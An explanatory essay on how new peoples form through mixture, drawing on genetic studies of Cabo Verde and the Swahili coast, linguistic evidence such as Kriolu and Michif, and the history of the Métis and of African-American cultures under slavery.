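A population that mixes once and then stays closed becomes more uniform with each generation. Verdu and Rosenberg, in *A General Mechanistic Model for Admixture Histories of Hybrid Populations* (2011), calculated how quickly this happens if partners pair at random. If a share *m* of the founders are African, the average African share remains *m*. The variance, which measures how widely individuals are spread around the average, is

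*m*(1 − *m*) / 2^*g*

after *g* generations. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the shares themselves.

The formula follows from counting ancestors. Each founder is either wholly African or wholly European. Someone born *g* generations later has 2^*g* places for founders in the family tree, and each has a probability *m* of being filled by an African. The person's African share is the fraction of those places filled by Africans. In the first generation there are only two places, so many children have two African parents or two European ones. By the tenth there are 1,024, and nearly everyone's African share is close to *m*.

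On Santiago, the first island settled, the mean African share, *m*, is about 0.71. After ten generations the variance should be 0.71 × 0.29 / 1,024, or about 0.0002, a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Nearly everyone should have an African share between 68 and 74 per cent. But in *A genetic and linguistic analysis of the admixture histories of the islands*, Laurent, Szpiech and colleagues (2023) found a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so shares of 60 or 80 per cent are ordinary there.

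The settlement was about twenty generations ago, for which the formula predicts a spread of less than a twentieth of a point. If we instead calculate *g* from the observed spread, the mixture appears to be a little over four generations old, which would date it to the 1860s. African Americans give a similar result. According to *On the number of genealogical ancestors tracing to the source groups of an admixed population*, their African ancestry averages about 80 per cent with a standard deviation of about 10 points, for which the formula gives exactly four generations.

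Part of the gap arises because the formula treats a person's ancestry as the average over all the founders in the family tree, when people actually inherit unequal amounts of DNA from 1,024 ancestors and none from some of them. According to *Accounting for long-range correlations in genome-wide simulations of large cohorts*, this chance in inheritance becomes the larger source of variation at roughly ten generations. If it equals the variation the formula already counts at that point, the predicted standard deviation rises from 1.4 to about 2 points, still far below 10.4.

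Later migration can add much more variation in ancestry, because new arrivals are wholly African or wholly European. In Verdu and Rosenberg's model of steady migration, if newcomers make up a share *s* of the parents in every generation, in the same African and European proportions as the founders, the variance settles at *m*(1 − *m*) × *s*/(1 + *s*). To produce the spread on Santiago, *s* would have to be about 5.5 per cent, or one parent in eighteen.

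Mating within groups also keeps the spread of ancestry shares wide. *Interpreting SNP heritability in admixed populations* models this kind of mating with the correlation between partners' ancestry shares, *r*, which is 0 if people pair at random and 1 if partners always have equal shares. Each generation multiplies the variance by (1 + *r*)/2, so random mating halves it and a higher correlation preserves more of it. Korunes and colleagues inferred parents' ancestry from their children's DNA and found such a correlation on the islands, apparently strongest on Santiago.

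The table applies these formulas to Santiago. The fifth and sixth rows use a hypothetical wave in which a fifth of one generation's parents are new arrivals from Africa and the rest are 64 per cent African.

| Assumed history | Predicted standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| One mixture ten generations ago, random mating | 1.4 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.3 between partners | 5.3 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 | 10.8 |
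| Steady arrivals, 5.5 per cent of parents in each generation | 10.4 |
| A wave of arrivals five generations ago, random mating | 2.6 |
| The same wave, with a correlation of 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Observed | 10.4 |

The mixture is twenty generations old. For mating within groups to account for the whole spread over that time, the correlation would have to stay at about 0.73, which is hard to believe, though mating within groups would be enough if the mixture were only ten generations old. A single late wave could not account for the whole spread either. A combination of the two is the most likely explanation, and the islands' history supports both.

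Individual ancestry on Santiago varies so widely that an average can mislead about continuity. The island's two ancestral groups are still not fully mixed by descent after five and a half centuries. Yet an islander who is 55 per cent African and one who is 85 per cent African are equally Cabo Verdean, both to themselves and to others.

### Nine islands

Laurent and colleagues studied 233 unrelated Kriolu speakers, 225 of them born in Cabo Verde, and compared their DNA with that of nearly 5,000 people from 77 populations elsewhere. African ancestry among the islanders averaged 59 per cent but varied considerably from island to island.

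| Birthplace | Average African share (per cent) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 71 | 10.4 |
| Maio | 70 | 5.3 |
| Brava | 51 | 5.8 |
| Fogo | 48 | 6.9 |
| All of Cabo Verde | 59 | 12.0 |

Cape Verdeans descend mainly from fewer groups than the history of the slave trade would suggest, because many of the people who passed through the islands left descendants elsewhere or none at all. Ships brought captives from many parts of western and central Africa, and pirates and merchants came from several European countries. But almost all of the European ancestry resembles that of people from Spain, the study's sample for the whole Iberian peninsula, and almost all of the African ancestry resembles that of the Mandinka and Wolof of Senegambia. Other African regions contribute between 1 and 6 per cent on most islands and practically nothing on Fogo and Brava. Kriolu shows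 a similar pattern, with clear traces of Mande languages, Wolof and Temne but few of the Bantu languages of central Africa.

To date the mixture, the team simulated thousands of possible histories for each island and looked for those that best matched the real DNA. On six islands, the best fit was an initial mixture followed by two separate waves of migration from each continent. On the other three, migrants from one of the continents arrived steadily instead of in waves. Most of the mixing seems to have happened between the fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, and again in the nineteenth, around the abolition of the slave trade and of slavery. There was little mixing in between, even though the slave trade was then at its height.

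The researchers suggest this was because many captives in that period were only passing through on their way to the Americas, and because the law had come to separate enslaved and free people much more strictly. If they are right, the number of people brought together does not reliably predict how far they merge. But the simulations assumed random mating, which the researchers themselves doubted, and the history of one island, Sal, remained unclear.

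Among the people of Brava, Maio, Boa Vista and São Vicente, the first mixture appears to be much older than the first lasting settlement of their islands. The settlers were probably already of mixed descent when they arrived. Their parent group was largely the recently formed population of the islands settled earlier, and the Portuguese and Mandinka were more distant ancestors.

### Genes and ways of speaking

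The same islanders also each watched a silent film of about six minutes and then described it in everyday Kriolu. The researchers sorted the 92,432 recorded words by origin. About 80 per cent were Portuguese with no identifiable African influence. About 12 per cent were either African or of mixed African and European origin, and the researchers used the share of these words in each person's speech as an African speech score.

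Speakers with more African ancestry tended to have higher scores. The correlation was weak (0.21) but unlikely to be due to chance. Vocabulary is not inherited through DNA, so the link must come from something that accompanies ancestry. Children learn to speak from their parents, who also give them their genes. Both ancestry and speech also vary by place. The farther apart two people were born, the more they differed in genes (a correlation of 0.29) and in speech (0.28).

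Santiago has both more African ancestry and more African words than the other islands, but this difference cannot fully explain the link. Verdu and colleagues had already found the same link among people from Santiago alone, in *Parallel trajectories of genetic and linguistic admixture in a genetically admixed creole population* (2017). Differences between villages could still contribute.

Most of the variation in speech has other causes. Speech also differed by age, even after adjusting for birthplace, which shows that people learn from their own generation as well as from their parents. As in Haiti, the islanders' ancestry and vocabulary come mainly from different sources. The average islander's ancestry is 59 per cent African, but only about one word in eight has an identifiable African source.

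### Fathers, mothers and the Swahili coast

The overall shares also don't show which ancestors were men and which were women. Because women have two X chromosomes and men have one, a population's X chromosomes come disproportionately from its female ancestors. Korunes and colleagues estimated the African share at 76 per cent on the X chromosome, against 60 per cent on chromosomes other than X and Y. The founding couples were therefore mostly European men and African women. A Portuguese official counted 118 Europeans on Santiago in 1513, only four of them single women. Enslavers coerced enslaved women into sex, and after abolition, European men's wealth and control of land continued to put pressure on African women. The overall shares would be the same if the founders had married freely.

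In Cabo Verde the fathers' language supplied most of the words, but on the medieval Swahili coast of East Africa, where there was a similar imbalance between men and women, the mothers' language did. Brielle and colleagues (2023), in *Entwined African and Asian genetic roots of medieval peoples of the Swahili coast*, analysed DNA from 80 people who lived between about 1250 and 1800, most of them in coastal trading towns. Many had more than half of their ancestry from Africa, mainly through women. Much of the rest came from Asia, mainly through Persian men, and some people had more than half of their ancestry from Asia. The two populations had begun to mix by about the year 1000, when many people on the coast were adopting Islam.

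These townspeople's descendants speak Swahili, an African language with many Arabic loanwords but Bantu grammar and basic vocabulary. From the language alone, a historian might have guessed that the Asian contribution to the population was small, whereas the male line of descent might have led them to expect a form of Persian. In the coast's own chronicles, princes from Persia founded the towns. Many modern scholars had dismissed this story, but the DNA gives it some support.

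The evidence is limited because many of the graves belonged to the towns' elite, who may have had more Asian ancestry than their neighbours. People on the coast today also have a different mix of ancestry, because Africans and Arabians continued to arrive. Most of the foreign ancestors were men, as in Cabo Verde, but their language largely prevailed in Cabo Verde and left mainly loanwords on the coast. This difference probably depended more on the circumstances in each place than on the shares of ancestry. The Portuguese ruled a colony of captives from several language groups, whereas the Persians joined towns in a region where people already spoke Bantu languages.

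### When populations mix, do their languages?

Graff, Blasi and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of genetic admixture reveal similar rates of borrowing across diverse scenarios*, looked for a general pattern across many populations, using mixed ancestry as evidence of past contact. They searched DNA from 4,768 people in 558 populations, along with earlier studies, for populations with ancestry from two distinct sources. They kept only cases where the two sources spoke unrelated languages, so that shared features could not come from a common ancestral language. This gave 126 pairs, each matching a mixed population's present language with the languages of one group that had contributed to its ancestry, such as Quechua and Spanish.

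The researchers then counted shared structural features, such as whether the object follows the verb, and left out borrowed words. They compared the result with the level of sharing expected between unrelated languages in general. In a database of grammar, contact raised the chance of sharing a feature by 3.9 percentage points, from about 66 to 70 per cent. In a second database, which also covers sounds and patterns of word meaning, the increase was 7.2 points, from about 74 to 81 per cent. The increase was similar whether the groups had been neighbours or had met through European colonial expansion.

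The increase is real but modest. A population can get much of its ancestry from another group and still speak a language whose structure is much as one would expect without the contact. This describes the Swahili coast better than Cabo Verde. Creoles may be unusual, and a method that assigns each mixed population's language to an established family is not designed to study them.

Individual features also varied widely around these averages. In the grammar database, 34 per cent of the features were more often shared after contact, 48 per cent showed no clear change and 18 per cent were less often shared. In the second database, 8 per cent were less often shared. Anthropologists call this kind of divergence schismogenesis, in which groups in contact make themselves more different from each other. Scientific American's *Genetics Can Track How Languages Mixed in the Past* gives the example of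 the rhythm and intonation of speech. People under colonial rule often adopted those of the powerful, but where neither group dominated, speakers often kept or exaggerated their own.

Some of the divergence may be noise, since testing hundreds of features gives many opportunities for chance results, and the 8 per cent figure is less certain than the 18 per cent. But if speakers change a feature to sound different from their neighbours, the neighbours have influenced the language without passing anything on to it. A count of inherited and borrowed features would leave out this influence. Barth's view of ethnic groups would also predict this divergence, because people who mix may have more reason to mark the boundary between them.

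*An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity* (Graff, Ringen and colleagues, 2026) compared regions by dividing the world's land into cells about 500 kilometres across. For each cell, the team estimated how varied the local languages' structures and people's genes were. Isolated regions had low genetic diversity but varied language structures, while regions with more contact and migration had the reverse. This pattern held after the team allowed for climate, population density and the number of languages.

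Contact tends to make the genes within a region more varied and its languages more alike. The two studies are compatible because divergence affects only a minority of features. However, the regional pattern cannot show what happened to any particular people. Two neighbouring peoples might come to use the same word order but keep their own names, vocabularies and marriage rules.

### Why a genetic cluster is not a people

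When Laurent and colleagues ran ADMIXTURE with six clusters, one cluster appeared only in people from Cabo Verde, apart from a small share in some Wolof. This cluster could be seen as the genetic mark of a new people, since it appears in the descendants but hardly at all in the parent groups.

The cluster's distribution across the islands does not fit that reading. It is strongest on Sal, Boa Vista, São Nicolau, São Vicente and Santo Antão, and much weaker on Fogo, Brava and Santiago, where Cabo Verdean society began. If the cluster defined the Cabo Verdean people, most inhabitants of Santiago, the first island settled, would be only marginally Cabo Verdean, which nobody believes.

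The researchers also choose the number of clusters. With five, there is no Cabo Verdean cluster. With ten, there are two, and with fourteen and fifteen, more appear for Boa Vista and Fogo. Raising the number can therefore add clusters without any new people having formed. The sample also affects the results. The team limited most other populations to 50 people each so that no group would dominate, but included all 225 islanders, which probably made it easier for the program to find clusters among them.

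The cluster reflects isolation. A few families settled each island and their descendants married mostly among themselves, so some genetic variants became common by chance. The islanders' DNA contains many long stretches where the two copies of a chromosome are identical, a sign that a person's parents shared a fairly recent ancestor. People in a remote valley can show the same pattern without thinking of themselves as a separate people.

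Sometimes isolation produces both a genetic cluster and a people. On São Tomé, another island that the Portuguese colonized, the Angolares speak their own creole and are genetically very distinct from the other islanders. *The Genes of Freedom* attributes this to their origin as an isolated community of people who had escaped slavery. But the genetic difference is a by-product of their separation and is not what makes them Angolares. The Yao, who adopted outsiders in every generation, could remain one people while their genes came to resemble their neighbours'. A government may require a certain share of ancestry for membership of a people, but genetic studies cannot determine what that share should be.

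## Historical records: how the Métis became a people

The Métis became a people within the last 250 years, among traders, priests and officials who kept written records. Historians can use these records to study why some children of mixed marriages formed a separate people while others with the same kinds of ancestors did not, something DNA cannot show.

The records cover people who stayed put better than those who moved around, because priests and company clerks wrote about those who came to their mission or trading post and lost sight of them when they left for the plains. Macdougall and St. Onge (2013), in *Rooted in Mobility*, argue that this has led historians to treat the Red River settlement, now Winnipeg, as the centre of the Métis world. For the bison hunters of the plains, Red River was closer to the eastern edge than to the centre.

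### Mixed families that formed no new people

Marriages between French-speaking fur traders and Indigenous women became common in what is now western Canada in the second half of the eighteenth century. The trading companies encouraged them, because a trader's in-laws could help him survive and bring him business. According to the Métis writer who blogs as apihtawikosisan, wives often took their husbands and children to spend the winter with their own relatives, which saved the company the cost of feeding them.

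Children who grew up this way usually became Cree or Ojibwe, and others joined their fathers' people and became Canadian. Macdougall, Podruchny and St-Onge (2012), in *Cultural Mobility and the Contours of Difference*, consider this the usual result of such marriages. On the Atlantic coast, many Acadians had Mi'kmaq ancestors but remained a French people. In the French farming villages of the Illinois country, settlers raised the children of Indigenous mothers as French Catholics, and men came to prefer European wives as more European women arrived. By 1732 most women in one village, Kaskaskia, were ethnically French.

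Alaska under Russian rule is the closest parallel to the Canadian West. It too had a fur company and a workforce of mixed descent. The Russians called these workers Creoles, and they acted as go-betweens much as the Métis did. But the company controlled their status, marriages and upbringing. The historian Daniel Blumlo found that they came to identify mainly as Russians or as members of an Indigenous group. The fur trade and mixed marriages were evidently not enough to create a people.

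Even relatives could end up in different peoples. Devine's *The People Who Own Themselves* (2003) follows the Desjarlais family from colonial Louisiana to Alberta to show how social, economic and political circumstances produced various Aboriginal identities.

### Freemen and the pemmican trade

On the northern plains, some mixed families developed a livelihood that belonged to neither parent's people. In the late eighteenth century, traders from Montreal pushed far to the north-west, and their canoe crews needed nourishing food that was easy to carry. The best was pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat and fat. Trading companies opened posts on the plains to obtain it, and men who had left company service, whom traders called freemen, could support a family by hunting bison and selling the meat. *Metis of Western Canada* notes that local Indigenous bands accepted these men as husbands of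 their kinswomen.

The Canadian historian John Foster dated the origin of the Plains Métis to this period. In *Wintering, the Outsider Adult Male and the Ethnogenesis of the Western Plains* (1994), he argued that traders who spent the winter inland formed bonds with Indigenous people and came to value independence. Their children had good reason to marry one another. A young hunter who married another freeman's daughter gained in-laws in the same trade, while one who married into a Cree band might be drawn into its way of life.

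In *The crucible*, Swan dates this freeman culture to the 1770s but finds that no one expressed it as a separate ethnic identity until 1815–1816. If she is right, the way of life preceded the identity by about forty years. But the freemen left few writings, so they may have thought of themselves as distinct well before anyone wrote it down.

### Seven Oaks

In 1812 settlers began arriving at Red River to found a colony under the Hudson's Bay Company, the rival of Montreal's North West Company. The colony was short of food, so in 1814 its governor, Miles Macdonell, banned the export of pemmican from the district. He later banned hunting bison on horseback. The Métis Museum points out that the Métis hunted on horseback and the settlers on foot. The two orders therefore threatened the livelihood of the Métis in particular, which gave mixed families a common grievance.

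According to the Indigenous Peoples Atlas of Canada, the Métis kept hunting and trading, arrested Macdonell and ordered the settlers to leave. A new governor, Robert Semple, renewed the ban on pemmican. On 19 June 1816, at Seven Oaks, his party met a group of Métis led by Cuthbert Grant, the son of a North West Company partner. Albertasource's *Rivalry and Union(1821)/Seven Oaks* reports that Semple and twenty colonists died, as did one man on the Métis side.

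In the same decade the Métis raised their own flag and sang about the *Bois-Brûlés* ("burnt woods"), a name for people of mixed descent. In their manifestos they called themselves *La Nouvelle Nation*, "the New Nation". These are the earliest clear signs that they saw themselves as a people.

Historians disagree about how much of this was the Métis' own idea. Some have held that the North West Company invented the Métis nation to use its fighters against a competitor. *The Origins of Metis Nationalism and the Pemmican Wars, 1780-1821* describes this interpretation but argues that the conflict forged a real nationalism. Gerhard Ens takes a middle position, arguing that the Métis did not fight at Seven Oaks as nationalists but that the battle awakened their sense of common rights. Macdougall and St. Onge add that Grant and others who marched on Red River had worked at the pemmican posts farther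 west, so they had their own interests to defend.

The company benefited from Métis nationalism and may well have encouraged it. But the company merged with its rival in 1821, and the Métis went on acting as a people long afterward.

### Hunting brigades

After the merger, the Hudson's Bay Company encouraged former employees and freemen to settle at Red River with their families. It was less sure what to do with the hunters, whom officials thought too independent and too close to their Indigenous relatives. It steered many of them to White Horse Plains, on the western edge of the settlement, and gave Grant the honorary title "Warden of the Plains" so that he would keep them in order. In 1825 the company's northern council directed its officers to treat freemen and "half-breed" hunters as if they were Indians. "Half-breed", now offensive, was then the usual English term for the Métis. So a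 decade after the Métis had declared themselves a nation, the main authority in the region still classed many of them with one of their parent groups.

The hunters could run a working government without the company, though only for the length of a hunt. In June 1840 the writer and official Alexander Ross watched a caravan of carts leave Red River for the plains. At Pembina, now in North Dakota, the hunters called a roll of 1,630 people, settled the rules for the journey and installed officers, all without writing anything down. At night they parked the carts side by side in a ring, with the tents and animals inside.

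Ross and later writers were mainly interested in the political and military side of the hunt. Macdougall and St. Onge instead studied how the hunters were related. They took the names of several men in one hunting brigade from the memoir of a former member, Norbert Welsh, then used church registers, censuses and land records to reconstruct the men's families. The brigade, led by Charles Trottier, had about thirty families, or 300 people. Trottier, his brother Antoine and another member, Moise Landry, had married three sisters named Laframboise, and a fourth man, Isidore Dumont, had married the sisters' aunt. Marriages also linked different brigades. Three sisters named Wilkie, for example, married men from three separate brigades.

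Macdougall and St. Onge conclude that related women held the brigades together, and that Foster was wrong to give men the central role. The marriages support this for the mid-nineteenth century. They are weaker evidence about the 1770s, the period Foster was trying to explain, when there were no western missions to keep registers.

Métis families balanced marriages that tied their own communities together with marriages that made allies outside them. Macdougall and colleagues contrast the Métis with Jews and Roma, who have relied more on marriage within the group. The Métis also did not divide strictly by their fathers' origins. The Wilkie sisters' father, who was recorded as a "Scottish Halfbreed", led a brigade in a trade that historians usually call French. The historian Irene Spry found that marriages between English-speaking and French-speaking Métis were fairly common.

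Divisions remained. Auguste Vermette recalled that hunters from the parishes of Saint-Norbert and Saint-Boniface did not get on well with those from White Horse Plains, whom they saw as a different sort of people. On the hunt the two groups camped four or five miles apart, close enough to help each other if the Sioux attacked. In Brubaker's terms, their groupness increased with danger. Nicole St-Onge and Carolyn Podruchny similarly argue that a firm Métis identity took shape only when outside threats forced people to act together.

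### Michif

In the same period some Métis created a language. The linguist Peter Bakker, who led the 2011 study of creole structure, describes it in APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on Michif and gives this example:

*Trwaa giiwaapamaawak lii faam.* ("I saw three women.")

| | *Trwaa* | *giiwaapamaawak* | *lii* | *faam* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | three | I saw them | the (plural) | woman |
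| Source | French *trois* | Plains Cree | French *les* | French *femme* |

The verb is a single Cree word that expresses the past tense, the person who saw and the people seen. Everything else is French, although a French speaker would not separate "three" from "women" in this way. Bakker estimates that 83 to 94 per cent of Michif nouns come from French and 88 to 99 per cent of verbs from Cree. Speakers also use both languages' gender systems at once. For example, *trok*, borrowed from the English *truck*, is both masculine, a French gender, and animate, a Cree gender that includes most means of transport.

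The makers of Michif must have been fluent in Cree, because a Michif verb, like a Cree one, can have thousands of forms. They must also have known French well, so they were much more like the young people of Kalkaringi than like the first speakers of Haitian Creole.

They also seem to have kept the language to themselves. In the 1980s, Métis elders recalled that relatives born around 1840 had spoken Michif, but the first written mention of it dates from the 1930s. French-speaking priests had lived among the Métis for generations, and some wrote at length about local languages without mentioning this one. Bakker infers that people spoke it only with one another and used French, Cree or Saulteaux (a western form of Ojibwe) with outsiders. Michif may instead have arisen later than he thinks, but people spoke almost the same Michif in settlements up to 1,000 kilometres apart, which is easier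 to explain if it had formed before their ancestors spread out.

As in Haiti, the language does not match its speakers' ancestry. Bakker lists only 17 marriages between 1767 and 1812 in which the wife's people are known, but eleven of the wives were Saulteaux or Ojibwe and two were Cree. He thinks the verbs are Cree because Plains Cree was the region's prestigious common language, which Saulteaux speakers also used outside the family.

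Many Métis never spoke Michif, and a person could be fully Métis without knowing it. In the communities where it survives, its speakers are a minority of the Métis, even among people their own age. Others spoke a distinctive French, a form of Cree with many French words, or English. Some speakers of this French or Cree also call their language Michif. Bakker also holds that mixed peoples seldom create mixed languages, and that it is hard to tell whether a new people or its new language comes first. Still, Michif is good evidence that the families who created it lived closely together and apart from others.

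### The provisional government of 1869 and 1870

By 1870 Red River had about 10,000 Métis, 1,600 whites and 600 Indians, according to census figures in a lecture by Thomas Berger, a lawyer who represented the Métis in a long lawsuit over the events that followed. Berger recounts in *The Manitoba Métis Decision and the Uses of History* that Canada set out in 1869 to acquire the Hudson's Bay Company's vast territory without consulting the people who lived there. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, expected incoming settlers to leave the inhabitants "altogether swamped".

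The Métis turned back Canada's surveyors and road builders, and their riflemen stopped Canada's new lieutenant governor from entering the territory. Under Louis Riel they formed a provisional government, which ran Red River until the summer of 1870. French-speaking and English-speaking Métis both came to support it, despite their religious differences. In March 1870 the government executed Thomas Scott, an Ontario man who had twice joined attempts to overthrow it, which caused an outcry in Ontario.

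Canada could not easily send troops before the spring, and Britain insisted that Canada negotiate. The negotiations led to the Manitoba Act of 1870, which created a province with two official languages and public support for Catholic schools. Section 31 set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families, enough to give each of the about 7,000 children about 200 acres.

The Métis had now brought a state to negotiate with them, which a collection of mixed families could hardly have done. But the provisional government acted for the whole settlement, including its white minority, so it was not strictly a government of the Métis people. Canada also saw the Métis differently from how they saw themselves. *The Red River Jig Around the Convention of "Indian" Title* (O'Toole, 2012) explains that the stated purpose of the land grant was to extinguish the "Indian title" of the Métis. Macdonald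 told parliament that this title came from their Indian heritage. The Act thus gave them land as descendants of their mothers' peoples and not as a nation.

### Scrip and dispersal

The children's land came too slowly to protect them. Riel fled when troops arrived in the summer of 1870, and many of the troops stayed as settlers. Thousands more followed, mostly Protestants from Ontario. Within ten years Manitoba had 60,000 people. If the Métis still numbered 10,000, their share of the population had fallen from about four-fifths to one-sixth.

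Officials made two allotments of the children's land and abandoned both. They also underestimated the number of children, and gave scrip, a certificate exchangeable for government land, to those left out. According to Law Times' *Government acted with persistent inattention and failed to act diligently*, officials based the scrip's value on 1879 land prices, so by 1885 it bought less land than the other children had received. Speculators ended up with much of the land. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the government had not carried out section 31 honourably.

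The government later used scrip across the North-West to end Métis land claims. Much of it was money scrip. Library and Archives Canada's *Métis Scrip Records* describes notes for $160 or $240 payable "to the bearer", which made them easy to sell. Scrip went to individuals and families, whereas First Nations (in Canada, Indigenous peoples other than the Inuit and Métis) made treaties as groups.

The choice between treaty and scrip divided people whose lives might be very similar. Library and Archives Canada notes that officials kept lists of Métis who withdrew from treaty, and of others who took scrip and later re-entered treaty. These lists show how poorly the government's two categories fitted families with relatives in both. They do not show that anyone changed peoples, since a family that needed money might leave a treaty without thinking of itself any differently.

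Many Métis moved west after 1870, partly because they had been dispossessed. The Trottier brigade had already left Red River for good by the early 1860s because the bison herds were retreating. Métis from Red River met other Métis on the plains whose families had lived there since the early 1800s. Some hunters followed the herds into Montana and married into the Assiniboine and Gros Ventre. According to the historian Michel Hogue, these mixed communities suffered as racial categories in the United States became more rigid and left no place for the Métis.

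### 1885

By the 1880s one of the main Métis centres was Batoche, on the South Saskatchewan River. When the Canadian government failed to settle Métis land claims there, Riel returned from exile and formed a second provisional government in March 1885. The old hunting families supplied much of its leadership, and the kinship ties they had used to organize the hunt also helped them organize for war. Charles Trottier was a member, and the war chief was Gabriel Dumont, who had married one of the Wilkie sisters and whose mother was the Laframboise sisters' aunt.

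On 24 April about 150 Métis and Indigenous allies fought a Canadian column of about 800 men at Fish Creek, and the Canadian general withdrew. Three weeks later his troops captured Batoche, and in November the government hanged Riel for treason. Some historians attribute the conflict to a conspiracy by officials and businessmen. St. Onge thinks there is probably some truth in this but objects that it makes the event look smaller than it was, because peoples in many parts of the world rose up as nation-states expanded into their lands.

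After 1885, severe discrimination led many Métis to hide their identity. The nation had lost its government and most of its land, but its families, stories and name survived.

### How many Métis peoples?

The modern argument about Métis origins began with *The New Peoples* (Peterson and Brown, 1985), a collection of essays that shifted attention from racial mixture to the way new peoples form. Peterson and Brown capitalized "Métis" for the nation of western Canada and used a small *m* for everyone else of mixed ancestry, including communities that felt distinct but had no national movement. In *Many Roads to Red River*, Peterson (1985) looked for Métis beginnings in the trading settlements of the Great Lakes between 1680 and 1815. By 2012 she was asking whether a new people had formed there, and whether the two spellings were still useful.

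Chris Andersen, a scholar of Native studies at the University of Alberta, objects to defining the Métis by mixture. In his view, every Indigenous people is biologically and culturally mixed, so mixture cannot set the Métis apart. Yet Canadians treat the Cree as a people and the Métis as a blend of two races. Andersen (2014), in *Métis*, argues that this racial definition weakens the Métis nation's ability to make political claims. Legault (2015), in *Metis*, a review of the book, describes Andersen's alternative, which defines a people as a political community formed through its history with other peoples, with shared norms about how they should treat one another.

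The history supports much of this argument. Adam Gaudry stresses in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Métis Are a People, Not a Historical Process* that mixed marriages were common but rarely produced new peoples. New peoples can also form without mixture. The Crow of the Great Plains were once Hidatsa, and became a separate people after a group moved west to follow their chief's vision.

But the Métis themselves talked about mixture. *Métis Identity* quotes Dumont's promise that the Métis would claim their rights as long as they had "a drop of French and Indian blood in our veins". Legault points out that many Métis still identify themselves by their mixed Indigenous ancestry. This does not refute Andersen, because a people can describe its origins as mixed without accepting everyone of mixed descent as a member. Riel's views are harder to reconcile with Andersen's, because in 1885 he wrote of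 a nation that would begin in the North-West but include Métis from all over North America.

Other scholars defend the existence of Métis communities farther east. Michel Bouchard and three colleagues argue in University Affairs' *We need a wider, more nuanced view of Métis diversity* that the Métis emerged along the fur-trade routes and had no single birthplace. They have studied families in the Ottawa Valley whom priests and officials called Bois-Brûlés, Métis or half-breeds. The neighbouring Anishinabe also used such names, and complained to the government about these families in 1874. Ontario Métis Facts, a site that campaigns for recognition of the Ontario communities, collects similar records from around the Great Lakes in *Historic Crown Recognition of Métis Communities* (2026).

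Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. In 1847 an Indian agent saw "a marked difference" between the Bois-Brûlés and other Indigenous people on Lake Huron. This was one outsider's impression, and it does not show how they differed from the French. The complaint of 1874 is better evidence, because it came from neighbours who treated the families as a separate group. The best evidence is from 1875, when the Métis of Fort Frances joined a treaty with Canada as a separate group. But Fort Frances is in north-western Ontario, which Gaudry already counts as part of the western Métis homeland, so this treaty does not support the case for communities farther east.

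Even if a distinct community existed in the east, it might have been a different people from the Métis of the plains. Apihtawikosisan accepts that other groups of mixed descent may have formed a common identity, but says that they should prove it and choose their own name. Bouchard and colleagues answer that the eastern families were related to western ones. Kinship alone does not show that they were one people, since western Métis were also related to the Cree. Better evidence would be that eastern families married mainly among themselves, acted together and considered themselves one people with the Métis of the plains. In *From New Peoples to New Nations*, Ens and Sawchuk (2016) take an approach close to Barth's and study how the Métis maintained a boundary through cultural, economic and political strategies. That approach allows for several origins, because separate communities can come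 to share a boundary later.

### Kin to both parents

The Cree, the Saulteaux and the French Canadians all still exist, so the Métis are a case of merger with surviving parents. The Métis did not need to claim to be the real heirs of any of these peoples. Préfontaine and Dorion write in *The Métis and the Spirit of Resistance* that the early Métis thought of themselves as a new nation, part of Indigenous and European traditions but also distinct from them.

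The Métis belonged to the Iron Confederacy, a military and trading alliance with the Cree, Assiniboine and Saulteaux. They joined it as relatives of these peoples but also as a separate people, since an alliance requires more than one party. They could be both because kinship is a relation between different people, like that between a niece and her aunt.

Land claims complicated the Métis' relationship with First Nations. When the Saulteaux chief Peguis made a treaty with the Hudson's Bay Company over the Red River colony, the Métis complained that nobody had consulted them. They were claiming a say over the land in their own right, but the title that Canada set out to extinguish in 1870 came to them through their mothers' peoples. Claiming that title meant stressing their descent from First Nations, even though their claim to be a nation depended on being distinct from them. The Cabo Verdeans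 never faced this difficulty because their islands had been uninhabited.

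## Historical records: peoples formed under slavery and conquest

Unlike Métis children, who usually had relatives from both parent peoples close by, captives on a slave ship had been permanently separated from their relatives. Slave traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the survivors and their descendants formed new peoples from Brazil to Virginia. Most of the written records come from those who bought and sold them. A clerk would note a man's price, age and perhaps a "nation" such as Congo or Ibo, but seldom how he prayed or whom he counted as family. Scholars have filled the gaps with the customs and memories of later generations, and since the 1940s they have disagreed about how much of this material is African in origin.

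### African survivals and new cultures

Many American scholars of the early twentieth century thought that slavery had stripped its victims of nearly everything African. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits set out to refute this view in *The Myth of the Negro Past* (1941). He had done fieldwork in Suriname, Haiti and the old West African kingdom of Dahomey, and his main evidence was matching customs in Africa and the Americas. In Haiti, for example, worshippers of the Dahomean serpent god Damballa identified him with Saint Patrick, whose pictures show snakes. Herskovits interpreted this as an African belief that had survived in a Catholic form.

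Herskovits's opponents replied that the captives came from too many peoples to have kept any one culture. He answered that they were considering the variety of all of Africa, whereas the captives came mostly from a "relatively restricted area". He called for a study of slave-trade documents to settle the matter, but historians began that work in earnest only decades later.

Matching customs is a risky method because two peoples can arrive at the same custom separately, and customs on both sides of the ocean had changed by the time Herskovits saw them. Boston Review's *Sidney Mintz in Memoriam* adds that Herskovits treated Black Americans as "passive vessels of the past". This is a little unfair, since he was interested in how people gave old customs new meanings, but he did look harder for what had survived than for what people had invented.

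Two other American anthropologists, Sidney Mintz and Richard Price, reversed this argument in a 1973 paper that became the book *The Birth of African-American Culture*. They wrote that the Africans who landed in the Americas were at first "crowds, and very heterogeneous crowds at that" (Mintz and Price, 1992). Their argument depends on the difference between knowing a custom and having an institution. A captive could remember what a priest did, but a priesthood also needs other priests, pupils and a congregation, and these had stayed in Africa.

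They imagined a woman on a new plantation who gives birth to twins. Nearly everyone there comes from a society where twins require special rites, but nobody from her own people knows how to perform them. Another woman, from a different people, had a relative who was a priestess of twins. She performs what she remembers of the rites, and from then on she is the plantation's specialist in twin births. Her rite draws on African knowledge, but no African people had exactly this rite, and the people who take part in it had never been a group before.

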